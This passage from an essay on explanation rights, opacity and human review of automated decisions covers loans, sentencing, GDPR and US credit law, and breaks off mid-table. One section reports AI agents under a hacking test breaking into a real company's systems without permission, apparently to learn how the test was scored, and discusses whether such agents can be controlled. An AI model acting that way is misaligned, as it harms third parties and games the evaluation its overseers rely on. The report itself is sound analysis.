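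Having an interest in explanations does not by itself give people a right to them. For Vredenburgh, a right also requires that explanations protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without placing an intolerable burden on anyone. She therefore asks for a general description of the rules rather than a personal account of each decision, and for free experts, similar to caseworkers in a benefits office, who can help people use it. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. This objection would not defeat Vaassen's argument, because he claims only that transparency is valuable as a means to autonomy and accepts that other goods can outweigh it.

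### Answering to the people one governs

Suppose, finally, that the refusal is correct and that nothing Dana could do in the next few years would change it. An explanation would save her some wasted effort, but it wouldn't get her the van. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes an argument that could still apply, because it starts from the power of the decision-maker instead of the needs of the person refused. In outline:

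1. People who govern others must keep to proper limits and procedures, and must have authority from those they govern.
2. They meet this standard only if the people they govern can find out whether they are meeting it.
3. People can't find this out unless those in power can explain how they make decisions and who makes them.
4. So those who govern through opaque systems must be able to explain their decisions.

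The second premise is the most surprising, since it seems possible to have authority that nobody can verify. Lazar replies with a story about a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop, and claims to be a constable. He is telling the truth, but you have no way to check. Lazar thinks the town tried to give him authority over you and failed.

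Lazar therefore thinks that those who govern owe the explanation mainly to the political community, and only partly to people like Dana. They needn't explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to explain any of them to somebody who has the right to ask. They can explain the system to elected representatives in private if publishing the details would help people cheat.

A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar people alike, who is responsible for it, and how easily the result could have been different. Suppose the bank's engineers trained two equally accurate models, one of which would have approved Dana, and chose the other because it ran slightly faster. The refusal then depended on the models' speed, which had nothing to do with her. The bank could disclose this without explaining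 the weights in either model.

It is less clear whether the argument covers a bank. Lazar lists decisions about creditworthiness among the ways companies exercise power, but his strictest standards apply to those who govern, that is, those who set and enforce an institution's rules. A state does this, as does a social media platform that decides what people may post. A bank that turns down a customer hardly governs her when there are nineteen other banks. But if all twenty use the same credit score, the score's maker comes much closer to governing her.

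A simpler argument applies to a single bank. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that people wouldn't tolerate a lender who decided by coin flip or by the colour of applicants' shoes, even if they were free to try another lender. When a decision matters this much, respect for the person requires the lender to have some justification for how it decides. The bank must therefore have good reasons and be able to defend its method, but the argument doesn't show that it must send Dana a personal explanation.

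### A thermostat, a medical scan and a loan

The three arguments vary greatly in strength from case to case. In the table's scan example, a doctor orders a scan and an opaque model reads it for signs of cancer.

| | Thermostat | Medical scan | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correcting mistakes** | The occupant feels cold and turns the dial | A biopsy can check the result, even if nobody can explain it | Dana can't spot the wrong default unless she knows what counted against her |
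| **Planning** | The dial gives her all the control she needs | The patient needs to know her diagnosis and options, not how the model found the tumour | Dana needs to know what would change the result |
| **Answering for power** | She chose the temperature herself | The doctor advises, and the patient can say no | The bank decides, and its interests differ from hers |

Opacity matters for the loan because Dana cannot protect herself without an explanation. The occupant can do everything at issue in these arguments without knowing how the thermostat works, so its opacity hardly matters.

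The scan is harder to classify. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that black-box medicine conflicts with the ideal of doctors and patients deciding together using shared information. Their objection is stronger when a model recommends a treatment than when it detects a tumour. If it recommends surgery because it was trained to maximise survival, a patient who would accept a shorter life to avoid serious side effects needs to know that. If a health insurer used the model's reading of the same scan to refuse to pay for treatment, the patient would be in much the same position as Dana, because an institution would be using the model against her, even though it was no more opaque than before.

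Vredenburgh sets a similar limit. Her right to explanation doesn't apply when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and an institution is distributing harms or things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. When it is distributing benefits, a more general explanation may be enough. She treats credit as an entitlement, and thinks one loan decision usually matters more than one employer's decision about a job application.

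### The case for trusting what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like these to argue that, in medicine, careful testing matters more than explanation. Explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Lazar raises the resulting objection to his own view: given two treatments, most people would prefer one that works better for unknown reasons to one that doctors can explain.

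Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply similar reasoning to medical AI. They think black boxes pose less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output if she has good evidence that the model is reliable, even though she can't follow how it reached the output.

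The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against treating interpretability as a goal in its own right. People want it as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and there may be better ways to achieve those. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its model disadvantages women can compare the model's decisions about men and women with similar finances, without knowing how the model works.

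So the bank might tell Dana that its model is right 95% of the time, more often than its loan officers ever were, and that she has no more reason to demand an explanation than a patient taking aspirin does.

### What a good average leaves open

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that someone can be justified in believing an output without being justified in acting on it. They acknowledge that Durán and Jongsma recognise this limit. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss the common criticism that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

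A lending decision depends on more than the prediction behind it. Suppose Dana applies for a $12,000 loan. The bank would make $1,500 in interest if she repaid and lose the whole $12,000 if she didn't, so it breaks even when her chance of repaying is 12,000/13,500, or about 89%. If a perfectly reliable model puts her chance at 85%, the bank will refuse her, although she would very probably have repaid. The cut-off protects the bank's money, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment is at least trying to do what is best for the patient.

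The bank might test its model by lending to 10,000 applicants regardless of the model's predictions, and find that 95% of the predictions were correct. That average could still hide poor results for a particular applicant's group.

| | Applicants | Correct predictions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | 9,000 | 97% | 270 |
| **Self-employed people** | 1,000 | 77% | 230 |
| **Everyone** | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

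The bank's claim is true, but for self-employed people like Dana the model is wrong almost a quarter of the time. The bank could fix this by testing each large group separately, without explaining anything. But people belong to many groups, and there may be too few self-employed couriers with two years of accounts to test. Even if the model were 99% accurate for people exactly like Dana, she would know only that it probably hadn't made a mistake in her case. If her file contains somebody else's default, she still has a complaint, however accurate the model is on average.

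Most lenders don't run such a test, because it means lending to people they expect to default. They normally find out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. Lazar makes the same point about bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts that he would be arrested again, nobody will know whether he would have been. Lazar thinks people can tolerate opacity in medicine because trials can verify the results, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share the same interests. The bank can verify its results only if it runs the test, and it doesn't share its applicants' interests.

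A medical model that is reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The models would have looked accurate in tests on past patients, but the researchers saw the danger because they could read what a simpler model had learned.

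These replies limit London's argument but don't defeat it, because if a readable model made more mistakes, the extra people it wronged would have a complaint too. Suppose the opaque model refuses 300 good applicants a year, and a readable one would refuse 400. If nobody could get the opaque model's refusals overturned, but explanations helped more than 100 of the 400 get theirs overturned, the readable model would wrong fewer people. If explanations helped fewer than 100, the bank would have to weigh the extra mistakes against the value of letting people understand and plan. If Rudin is right about data in tables, though, a bank may be able to use a readable model without making any extra mistakes.

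GOV-1 shows that, for planning, reliability is no substitute for an explanation. Reliability also doesn't fully answer Lazar, who compares relying on accuracy alone to accepting a wise and kind dictator. People would still have reason to overthrow the dictator because they have no control over how he uses his power.

### What a perfect explanation would leave out

Suppose the bank gives in and sends Dana an accurate letter saying that it refused her because she has been self-employed for only 14 months, and that it would have approved her after 24. She can now check the date and plan to reapply. She still doesn't know which company built the model, where its data came from, or whether it was designed to find people who would repay or people who would pay the most in fees.

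Smith (2025) argues in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* that explaining the outputs of public bodies' automated systems treats the problem as a lack of information about individual decisions, and draws attention away from who holds power and whether they are under any democratic control. Governments often buy these systems from for-profit companies, and responsibility is spread across so many organisations that a person who finds a mistake may not be able to tell who made it. Trade secrecy makes this worse. A public body can also produce explanations and paperwork that look like compliance while the system remains unfair.

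One of Smith's examples is a British tool that helps officials decide which marriages to investigate as possible shams. It considerably reduced staff numbers and initial processing times. If officials told a couple exactly why the tool had picked them, the couple could dispute the facts, but they wouldn't learn whether it picked couples of some nationalities far more often than others, or whether the government had accepted more false suspicions in return for lower costs.

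Another kind of transparency would answer much of this objection. Before a public body started using a system, it would publish what the system was for, what outcome it predicted, where the data came from, who supplied it and on what terms, how often it was wrong for different groups, and which official had approved it. This is close to what Lazar thinks those in power owe to the political community. The information would be for journalists, auditors, elected representatives and campaign groups, who can compare thousands of cases, rather than for individual applicants.

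But people who learn a system's purpose may object to the purpose itself. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* similarly argues that making facial analysis equally accurate for every racial group doesn't address the fear that governments will use it for oppression. Smith accepts transparency and technical tools, but wants them to come with public monitoring and a role for citizens in deciding how public bodies adopt these systems. If a council has to publish its plans before it signs a contract, residents can still stop the project. A letter that clearly explains a refusal to a claimant two years later comes too late for that.

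## What is lost when no human decides, and can a reviewer restore it?

If a public body published its automated system's purpose, error rates and suppliers, it would answer many complaints about opacity, but there would still be no person deciding individual cases. Some legal scholars think the lack of a human decision-maker is a loss in itself, however well people understand the system. Their arguments are easiest to assess by considering a fully transparent system.

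Imagine a country that sentences burglars by a published rule. The rule starts at 12 months in prison, adds six months for each conviction in the past ten years, then takes a quarter off the total for a guilty plea. Software reads the court's records and issues the sentence, and no judge can change it.

Marcus pleads guilty to a burglary and has two recent convictions, so his sentence is 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 months, less a quarter, which is 18 months. He worked this out before he went to court. His eight-year-old daughter has a terminal illness, and her doctors expect her to live for about another year.

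Marcus already fully understands his sentence, so explaining it to him would achieve nothing. If something is still wrong with how he was sentenced, opacity can't be the reason.

### What a judge could offer Marcus

One answer is that whoever punishes Marcus should be someone who could be in his place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions. A juror at a burglary trial knows that she could one day be the defendant, which may make her more careful about convicting. Software doesn't face that risk, because it can't go to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that machines may eventually make fewer mistakes than people, so they want a reason for human judgement that would still hold then.

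The published rule meets part of this demand, because the legislators who voted for it could go to prison under it too. But they were voting on burglars in general, and none of them had to look at Marcus and think about his daughter. The ideal also fits juries better than professional judges, since a well-paid judge is unlikely ever to stand trial for burglary.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop powerful people from punishing others more harshly than they would punish their own families, a rule that applies the same calculation to a legislator's son as to everyone else already partly achieves it.

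A judge could also show mercy. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. A judge who imagined herself in Marcus's position might let him stay at home until his daughter died. The country could amend its rule to delay prison for parents of dying children. That would help Marcus, but the next burglar might have a dying grandmother who brought him up, and any list of exceptions will leave somebody out.

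In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera make a similar point about human judgement in general. They argue that people can see what matters in a situation without having a rule for it, and that if anyone could turn this ability into rules, engineers would probably have built it into the machines already.

However, a machine-learned model doesn't need anyone to write the rules. It could learn from thousands of cases in which judges were merciful, and might then delay prison for Marcus and for the man with the dying grandmother. If mercy requires somebody to feel compassion and choose not to punish, the model would copy only the result of mercy, though Marcus might be quite happy with that.

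Another complaint is that automation fails to treat people as individuals. This is a good objection to a tool that predicts what Marcus will do from what similar people have done. But the published rule uses only his own crime, record and plea, so in that respect it treats him more as an individual than a judge who relies on a COMPAS score would. He can still complain that nobody paid attention to him, but that is a different objection, and it might also apply to a hurried judge.

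Finally, Marcus may want somebody to blame. Wood and Rebera note that humans can bear moral responsibility and machines can't. But because the rule is public, he can easily find out who is responsible for what. The legislature chose the 12 months, and if a clerk typed in a conviction that wasn't Marcus's, that was the clerk's mistake. He can't, however, find a person who chose this sentence for him and has to defend it. A judge applying a mandatory sentence wouldn't fill that role either, because she could say the law left her no choice.

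The lack of mercy and discretion is the hardest of these objections to address with a published rule. This fits the slider experiment, in which workers valued a human's discretion more than a human's presence.

### Huq's case against a right to a human

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq asks whether any of these concerns could justify such a legal right. He considers only state decisions that machine-learned tools could plausibly make, such as those on welfare claims and bail, where there are many similar cases and plenty of past data. Since people design and train all such tools, he thinks the right has to mean that a human judges the case after the machine has classified the person.

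Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, so she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq rejects every premise that could support a right to a human decision, even though this case seems to show why people need one.

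**Accuracy.** Huq thinks machine-learned tools often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a very effective model for finding defective water pipes, and the human method that replaced it found far fewer. He adds that people have no legal right to a correct decision, only to a process with an acceptable rate of mistakes. Criminal courts, for example, convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of them will be innocent.

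**People deserve a human hearing, even if it changes nothing.** Huq doubts that facing a human is always more dignified than facing a machine. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. He also suspects that the wish for a human may fade as people get used to machines. But a right to a human hearing wouldn't force a claimant to see an official, because she could decline to use it.

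**People need someone who can show mercy.** Marcus could have a right to put his case to somebody with the power to be merciful, without having a right to a shorter sentence. Huq replies that mercy is a gift, so nobody can have a right to it, but this doesn't rule out a right to be considered for it. Job applicants similarly have no right to a particular job, but they can reasonably expect the employer to read their applications.

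**The state must give reasons.** Huq points out that officials often don't. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives no reasons when it declines to hear a case. He also argues that machine decisions have reasons behind them, which the designers supplied when they chose what to predict and which data to use. Those reasons might justify having a background check, but they wouldn't explain why it flagged Taylor.

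Huq considers the objection that **the state must treat people as individuals**. He replies that human officials generalise too, and that general rules such as compulsory seat belts can be fair. He makes a partial exception for blame. Suppose nine in ten spectators at a match climbed over the fence without paying. If the police fined a spectator at random, they would probably fine a fence-climber, but the fine would give nobody a reason to buy a ticket, because people who bought one would be just as likely to be fined. Most of the state's machine-learned tools predict the future rather than assign blame, so he thinks the exception rarely applies.

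**A human check limits the power of the state.** Huq shares the worry about power but thinks individuals who each use a right alone can do little about it. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly and use audits to stop officials from relying too heavily on machines.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

Taylor's case suggests another premise, that people need a human to catch the machine's mistakes. Huq replies, in his most important argument, that a reviewer who can reverse wrong decisions can also reverse right ones, so review may increase the total number of mistakes.

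Suppose a housing authority's software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom qualified. All 1,000 ask for a review. The reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but also approves 90 of the 900 people who didn't qualify. The review raises the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 130, because 40 wrong rejections remain and 90 wrong approvals have been added. If the authority has a limited number of homes, some of those 90 people will get homes that would have gone to families who needed them more.

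Huq argues that limiting review to people who appeal might not help, because whether someone appeals probably depends more on their wealth and education than on the strength of their case. For every Catherine Taylor there may be what he calls an "Elizabeth Taylor", who doesn't qualify but argues well and wins.

Huq has some evidence that this happens. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. The guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm, are the nearest real equivalent of the rule that sentenced Marcus. Once judges could depart from them, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. One study found that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge might serve six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. Huq also cites research which found that probation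 officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate when they overrode it.

The sentencing evidence is weaker than it looks, because larger differences between judges' sentences don't necessarily mean that judges made mistakes. Some judges may have been responding to real differences between defendants that the guidelines ignored. Huq doubts this, and the racial disparities give him good reason, but he accepts that disparities alone don't prove a system is flawed.

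The evidence about probation officers also concerns a different task from the one in Taylor's case. The officers were second-guessing predictions about what people would do, while the person who helped Taylor found a mistake about something that had already happened. Checking whether a record is correct is much easier than predicting crime, so people who are bad at predicting could still be good at checking. An authority could therefore let reviewers correct the facts in a file but not overrule the software on anything else. In the housing example, a reviewer with this narrower power might still find many of the 60 mistakes and make far fewer than 90 new ones.

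### A right to a good machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed data and must meet common industry performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details for later work. If a tool makes too many mistakes, he would have the state fix it for everyone instead of hearing individual appeals.

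In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, the outcomes it rates as 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. If 30% of defendants reoffend, a tool that gives every defendant a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish those who will reoffend from those who won't. Huq uses "calibrated" more broadly, and courts would need to define that broader meaning. They would also need data that often isn't available. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of criminal risk tools measure calibration.

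The proposal also offers little to someone like Taylor. For Huq, the important question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake in her case. If the system was sound, she was simply unlucky, and he thinks a human wouldn't have reduced the number of mistakes overall. That may be true, but it would be odd to tell her so when someone could correct the mistake by spending ten minutes with her file. The state could offer both a sound system and a human who checks the facts.

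Huq also disagrees less with the defenders of human judgement than his title suggests. He thinks machines are unsuitable when there is nothing measurable to predict, or when a decision involves ethical judgement. How long Marcus deserves to spend in prison is partly an ethical question, so Huq wouldn't leave it to a machine-learned tool. They disagree mainly about bail, welfare and other decisions that depend largely on facts or predictions.

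### How well do people oversee machines?

Organisations often respond to concerns about automation by adding a reviewer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. He doubts that having somebody review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

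In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, but the evidence suggests they can't. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. He concludes that organisations should use human monitors only in the kinds of cases where there is proof that monitors prevent harm.

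Experts can make the same mistake. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became much less accurate, even the experienced ones. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of looking for evidence that it might be wrong. The EDPS sees the same danger in a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

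Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, however, found no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on risk tools. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, some judges saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment and others didn't. Those who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but both groups misjudged reoffending at similar rates. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence on judges faded over the years.

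Judges may be more willing than radiologists to trust their own opinion. The studies also measured different things. The radiologists saw suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong, which is the best way to catch people trusting a machine too much. The trial compared judges with and without advice, so it shows that the advice made little difference. It doesn't show that judges did better than the tool would have alone.

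To improve on the machine's decisions, a reviewer has to be right more often than the machine when they disagree. Whether that happens depends a good deal on the reviewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. The better judges seemed to pick out useful facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which may reflect prejudice.

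Whether machines are more accurate than people, as Huq claims, also depends on the machine. When researchers compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' unaided decisions, the PSA made more mistakes and was needlessly harsh about cash bail. Another study simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learned model, and estimated that the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

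These findings don't test the effect of opacity, because the PSA adds up points for nine factors and judges could understand it about as easily as an applicant can understand a lender's scorecard. Judges still often disagreed with it, and seeing its advice didn't noticeably improve their decisions.

### Reviewing a decision without the reasons for it

Opacity makes a reviewer's job harder. Suppose a model flags 100 benefit claims as fraudulent and is right about 80 of them. The reviewer sees only "high risk" beside each name. If she confirms all 100 flags, she accuses 20 honest people. If she clears 20 claims at random to look more thorough, she will on average clear four honest people and 16 fraudsters.

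| | Honest people accused | Fraudsters cleared | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confirm all 100 flags** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Clear 20 at random** | 16 | 16 | 32 |

Without more information, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by agreeing with the model every time. An agency that paid her to do this would be wasting its money, but she wouldn't be lazy or biased, because she can only accept the model's flags or guess.

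Now suppose the reviewer can see on her screen that the model flagged one claimant because he seems to own three cars. She can look up the registrations, discover that two of the cars belong to the previous tenant, and clear him. If the stated reason is the real one, it gives her something to check.

The EDPS recommends that systems also report their confidence levels. If the model's confidence were 95% for 60 of the claims and 57.5% for the other 40, the reviewer could expect to find 17 of the 20 honest people among the 40. She would know which claims to check most closely, but she still wouldn't know what to look for in them.

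Sometimes a reviewer can check a model's conclusion directly, without knowing how the model reached it. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff whose opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard watches the video, sees that the person has no weapon and does nothing. The review works even though nobody knows why the system made the mistake.

A reviewer can't check whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will reoffend, because it hasn't happened yet. A loan officer could read the file and make her own prediction. But if she disagreed with an opaque model, she couldn't tell whether she had noticed something the model didn't account for or the model had used a pattern she couldn't see. Opacity therefore hinders review most when the decision is a prediction, as many of the automated decisions that worry people are.

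A judge reviewing Marcus's sentence could be merciful without knowing how the software had reached 18 months, but she would need to know about his daughter and have the power to reduce the sentence. Opacity would still cause one difficulty, because if a secret model had already reduced his sentence for being a parent, she might unknowingly reduce it again for the same reason.

Even a reviewer who has good reasons in front of her may lack the time or authority to use them. If she must review 160 cases in an eight-hour day, she has three minutes for each. Green, who teaches at the Ford School, made a similar point to the Financial Times about overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads (Ford School, 2025). The EDPS adds that reviewers may be afraid to overrule a system in case it turns out to be right. In the A-level scandal, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the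 regulator used its formula.

A powerless reviewer can still take the blame. If the agency's model wrongly flags an honest man for fraud, the agency can say that a member of staff confirmed the flag, even though she had only three minutes to decide and saw only the words "high risk". Marcus would then have somebody to blame, but she would be the wrong person. The EDPS warns organisations against using human oversight to avoid responsibility in this way.

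### When AI agents act without permission

Loan models and sentencing rules produce an answer and then stop, whereas AI agents pursue a goal through many steps, such as running programs and sending messages, often without asking anyone before each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. Its investigators could study the agents' messages and reasoning afterwards, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

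So the agents' motives were not a complete mystery, even though a model's written reasoning can be misleading. People were alarmed mostly because the agents had attacked a real company without permission. A better explanation might have alarmed them more, as it might at the risk-scoring gate.

This suggests that people also worry about control, the power to limit what a system does and stop it in time. An explanation given afterwards doesn't provide control, and a human reviewer may not either. Wood and Rebera note that in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, no human is fast enough to intervene. They are most concerned about systems that are both opaque and able to act alone, because nobody knows which mistakes to guard against and people may be unable to stop one.

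Understanding can help with control if it comes early enough. Someone reading the agents' messages as they were written might have shut the agents down before they reached Hugging Face. But some kinds of control require no understanding. A company can cut an agent off from the internet, just as a cut-out can stop a boiler from overheating whatever the thermostat does. Neither measure explains anything or puts a human in charge of individual decisions. The grid of four loan refusals can't detect a worry about control, because the model can only approve or refuse a loan.

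## Does the law demand an explanation or a human?

Governments were writing rules about automated decisions decades before modern machine learning, and some recorded why. In the grid of four loan refusals, a law against unexplained decisions would cover the two made without reasons, whether by an officer or a model. A law against automation would cover both of the model's refusals, including the one with full reasons. American credit law targets unexplained refusals. French and EU laws have mostly targeted automation, although they also give people a right to find out how the machine decided.

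### Why France restricted automated decisions in 1978

In early 1974 the French press and public objected strongly to plans for government computer files, including SAFARI, a project to use a single identifier for each person across all public records. The government appointed a commission to suggest safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few cases in which computers had already harmed people's freedom, but it expected more as their use spread.

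One of the commission's concerns was the loss of human judgement. Computers sort people into categories, and the commission thought that some nuances of feeling and morality would always escape them. It saw no harm in an official using a computer to prepare a decision, as long as the official really exercised judgement before making it. But it considered leaving a computer to assess human situations an abdication. It also thought computers' reputation for never making mistakes was dangerous, because people would trust results based on wrong data or bad reasoning.

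The commission worried about opacity as well. It imagined a business owner who is refused credit because of a program he knows nothing about and data he can't check, and asked whether he would feel entirely free. It wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that came out of computers, and organisations to keep a record of the reasoning in their programs. Like Weizenbaum a few years earlier, it noticed that the officials responsible for a decision usually couldn't analyse a complicated model, so they had only common sense to challenge the specialists who built it with.

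The commission didn't object to all automation. It thought payroll software was harmless, for instance, because such software applies precise rules to objective facts and leaves little to interpret. It considered heavier social control and more unequal relations within society the greatest threats, ahead of both opacity and automation.

The law that followed, passed in January 1978, dealt with both worries. Article 2 of its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing decisions about a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

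Article 2 applied only to judgements of human conduct that relied on a profile, so it did not affect payroll software. This made it narrower than the unconditional ban on automated decision-making that Kayser-Bril (2019) describes in *Automating Society 2019*. Article 3 was broader because it applied even if a human made the final decision. But it applied only when a computer was used, so a loan officer who turned somebody down after reading a paper file did not have to explain why.

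### The "data shadow" and the cash machine

The EU took a similar approach in its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied only if the decision significantly affected them or changed their legal position, and if the processing evaluated something personal, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work.

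Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes the reasons the European Commission gave while drafting the article. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions important to them. If a powerful institution decided solely from somebody's "data shadow", that person could not influence the result. In 1992 the Commission added that a machine's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so the human in charge might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

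Neither of these reasons depends on opacity. The first is closer to a worry about recourse, since an applicant could understand her data shadow perfectly and still have no say in the decision. The second is what psychologists now call automation bias, and a clerk can rely too heavily on a scorecard even if he finds it easy to read. Bygrave also sees a concern for human dignity behind the article, and suggests that being judged by a machine might sometimes be a significant effect in itself.

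The Commission accepted that a bank could approve loans by score alone. But if the score was too low, the bank had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by waiting until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of her case. The rule did not cover a cash machine that refused to pay out because a customer had exceeded her credit limit, since the machine hadn't evaluated her as a person. The drafters therefore separated everyday machines from worrying ones by whether the machine judged somebody's character, not by whether anybody could understand it.

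This test would have missed some harmful systems. Bygrave wasn't sure that Article 15 covered an automated pension decision based only on a person's income and assets, though he thought there were good grounds for saying it did. Robodebt made a similar calculation. It applied a precise rule to objective facts, as payroll software does, but the rule was wrong.

The directive also gave people a right to know the logic of decisions covered by Article 15. Bygrave infers that organisations had to understand and document that logic themselves. They could protect their trade secrets, but not by refusing to provide any information at all.

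In practice Article 15 was weak. Bygrave compares it to a house of cards, because the right did not apply if any one of its many conditions was unmet. Even someone who objected successfully was entitled only to a critical review of the criteria, which the organisation could then leave unchanged.

### American lenders must give reasons

The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and amended it in 1976 to give rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. It must give her the main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It can't just reply that her score was too low.

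These rules apply equally to a loan officer and a model, and they don't entitle anybody to a human decision. In the grid, both opaque refusals would break the law and both explained ones would comply.

The explanation can be very short, though. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, a lender must identify the factors behind a refusal, but it doesn't have to make a nonintuitive rule seem sensible.

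Even a short reason could help Dana, the courier whose credit file contains another customer's default. If an American lender told her it refused her because of a past default, she would know what to look for in her file. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. She could then get a free copy and dispute the entry without speaking to a loan officer.

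Neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for AI. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised that a lender can't excuse missing reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders shouldn't pick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one. A regulator can withdraw advice like this, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself.

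Learned models make the duty harder to meet. In the two-debt network, a lender using Shapley values can attribute the decision to the car loan, the credit card or neither, depending on whom it compares the applicant with. The law requires lenders to give the real reasons, but it doesn't fully settle what those are when the effect of one fact depends on another.

### Article 22, step by step

The EU replaced its directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers automated decisions, and works roughly as follows:

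1. Somebody must be subject to a decision based on the processing of personal data.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. If a human really decides, Article 22 doesn't apply.
3. The decision must have a legal effect, such as ending a benefit, or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
4. If it meets all these conditions, the organisation needs an exception. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, a law must authorise it, or the person must have explicitly consented.
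5. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

There are stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health records. The table applies the main steps to three familiar systems.

| | Thermostat | Ticket gate | Loan refused by a model |
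|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision about a person, based on personal data?** | Usually not, since it responds to the temperature of a room | Sometimes, though a paper ticket may not identify the passenger | Yes |
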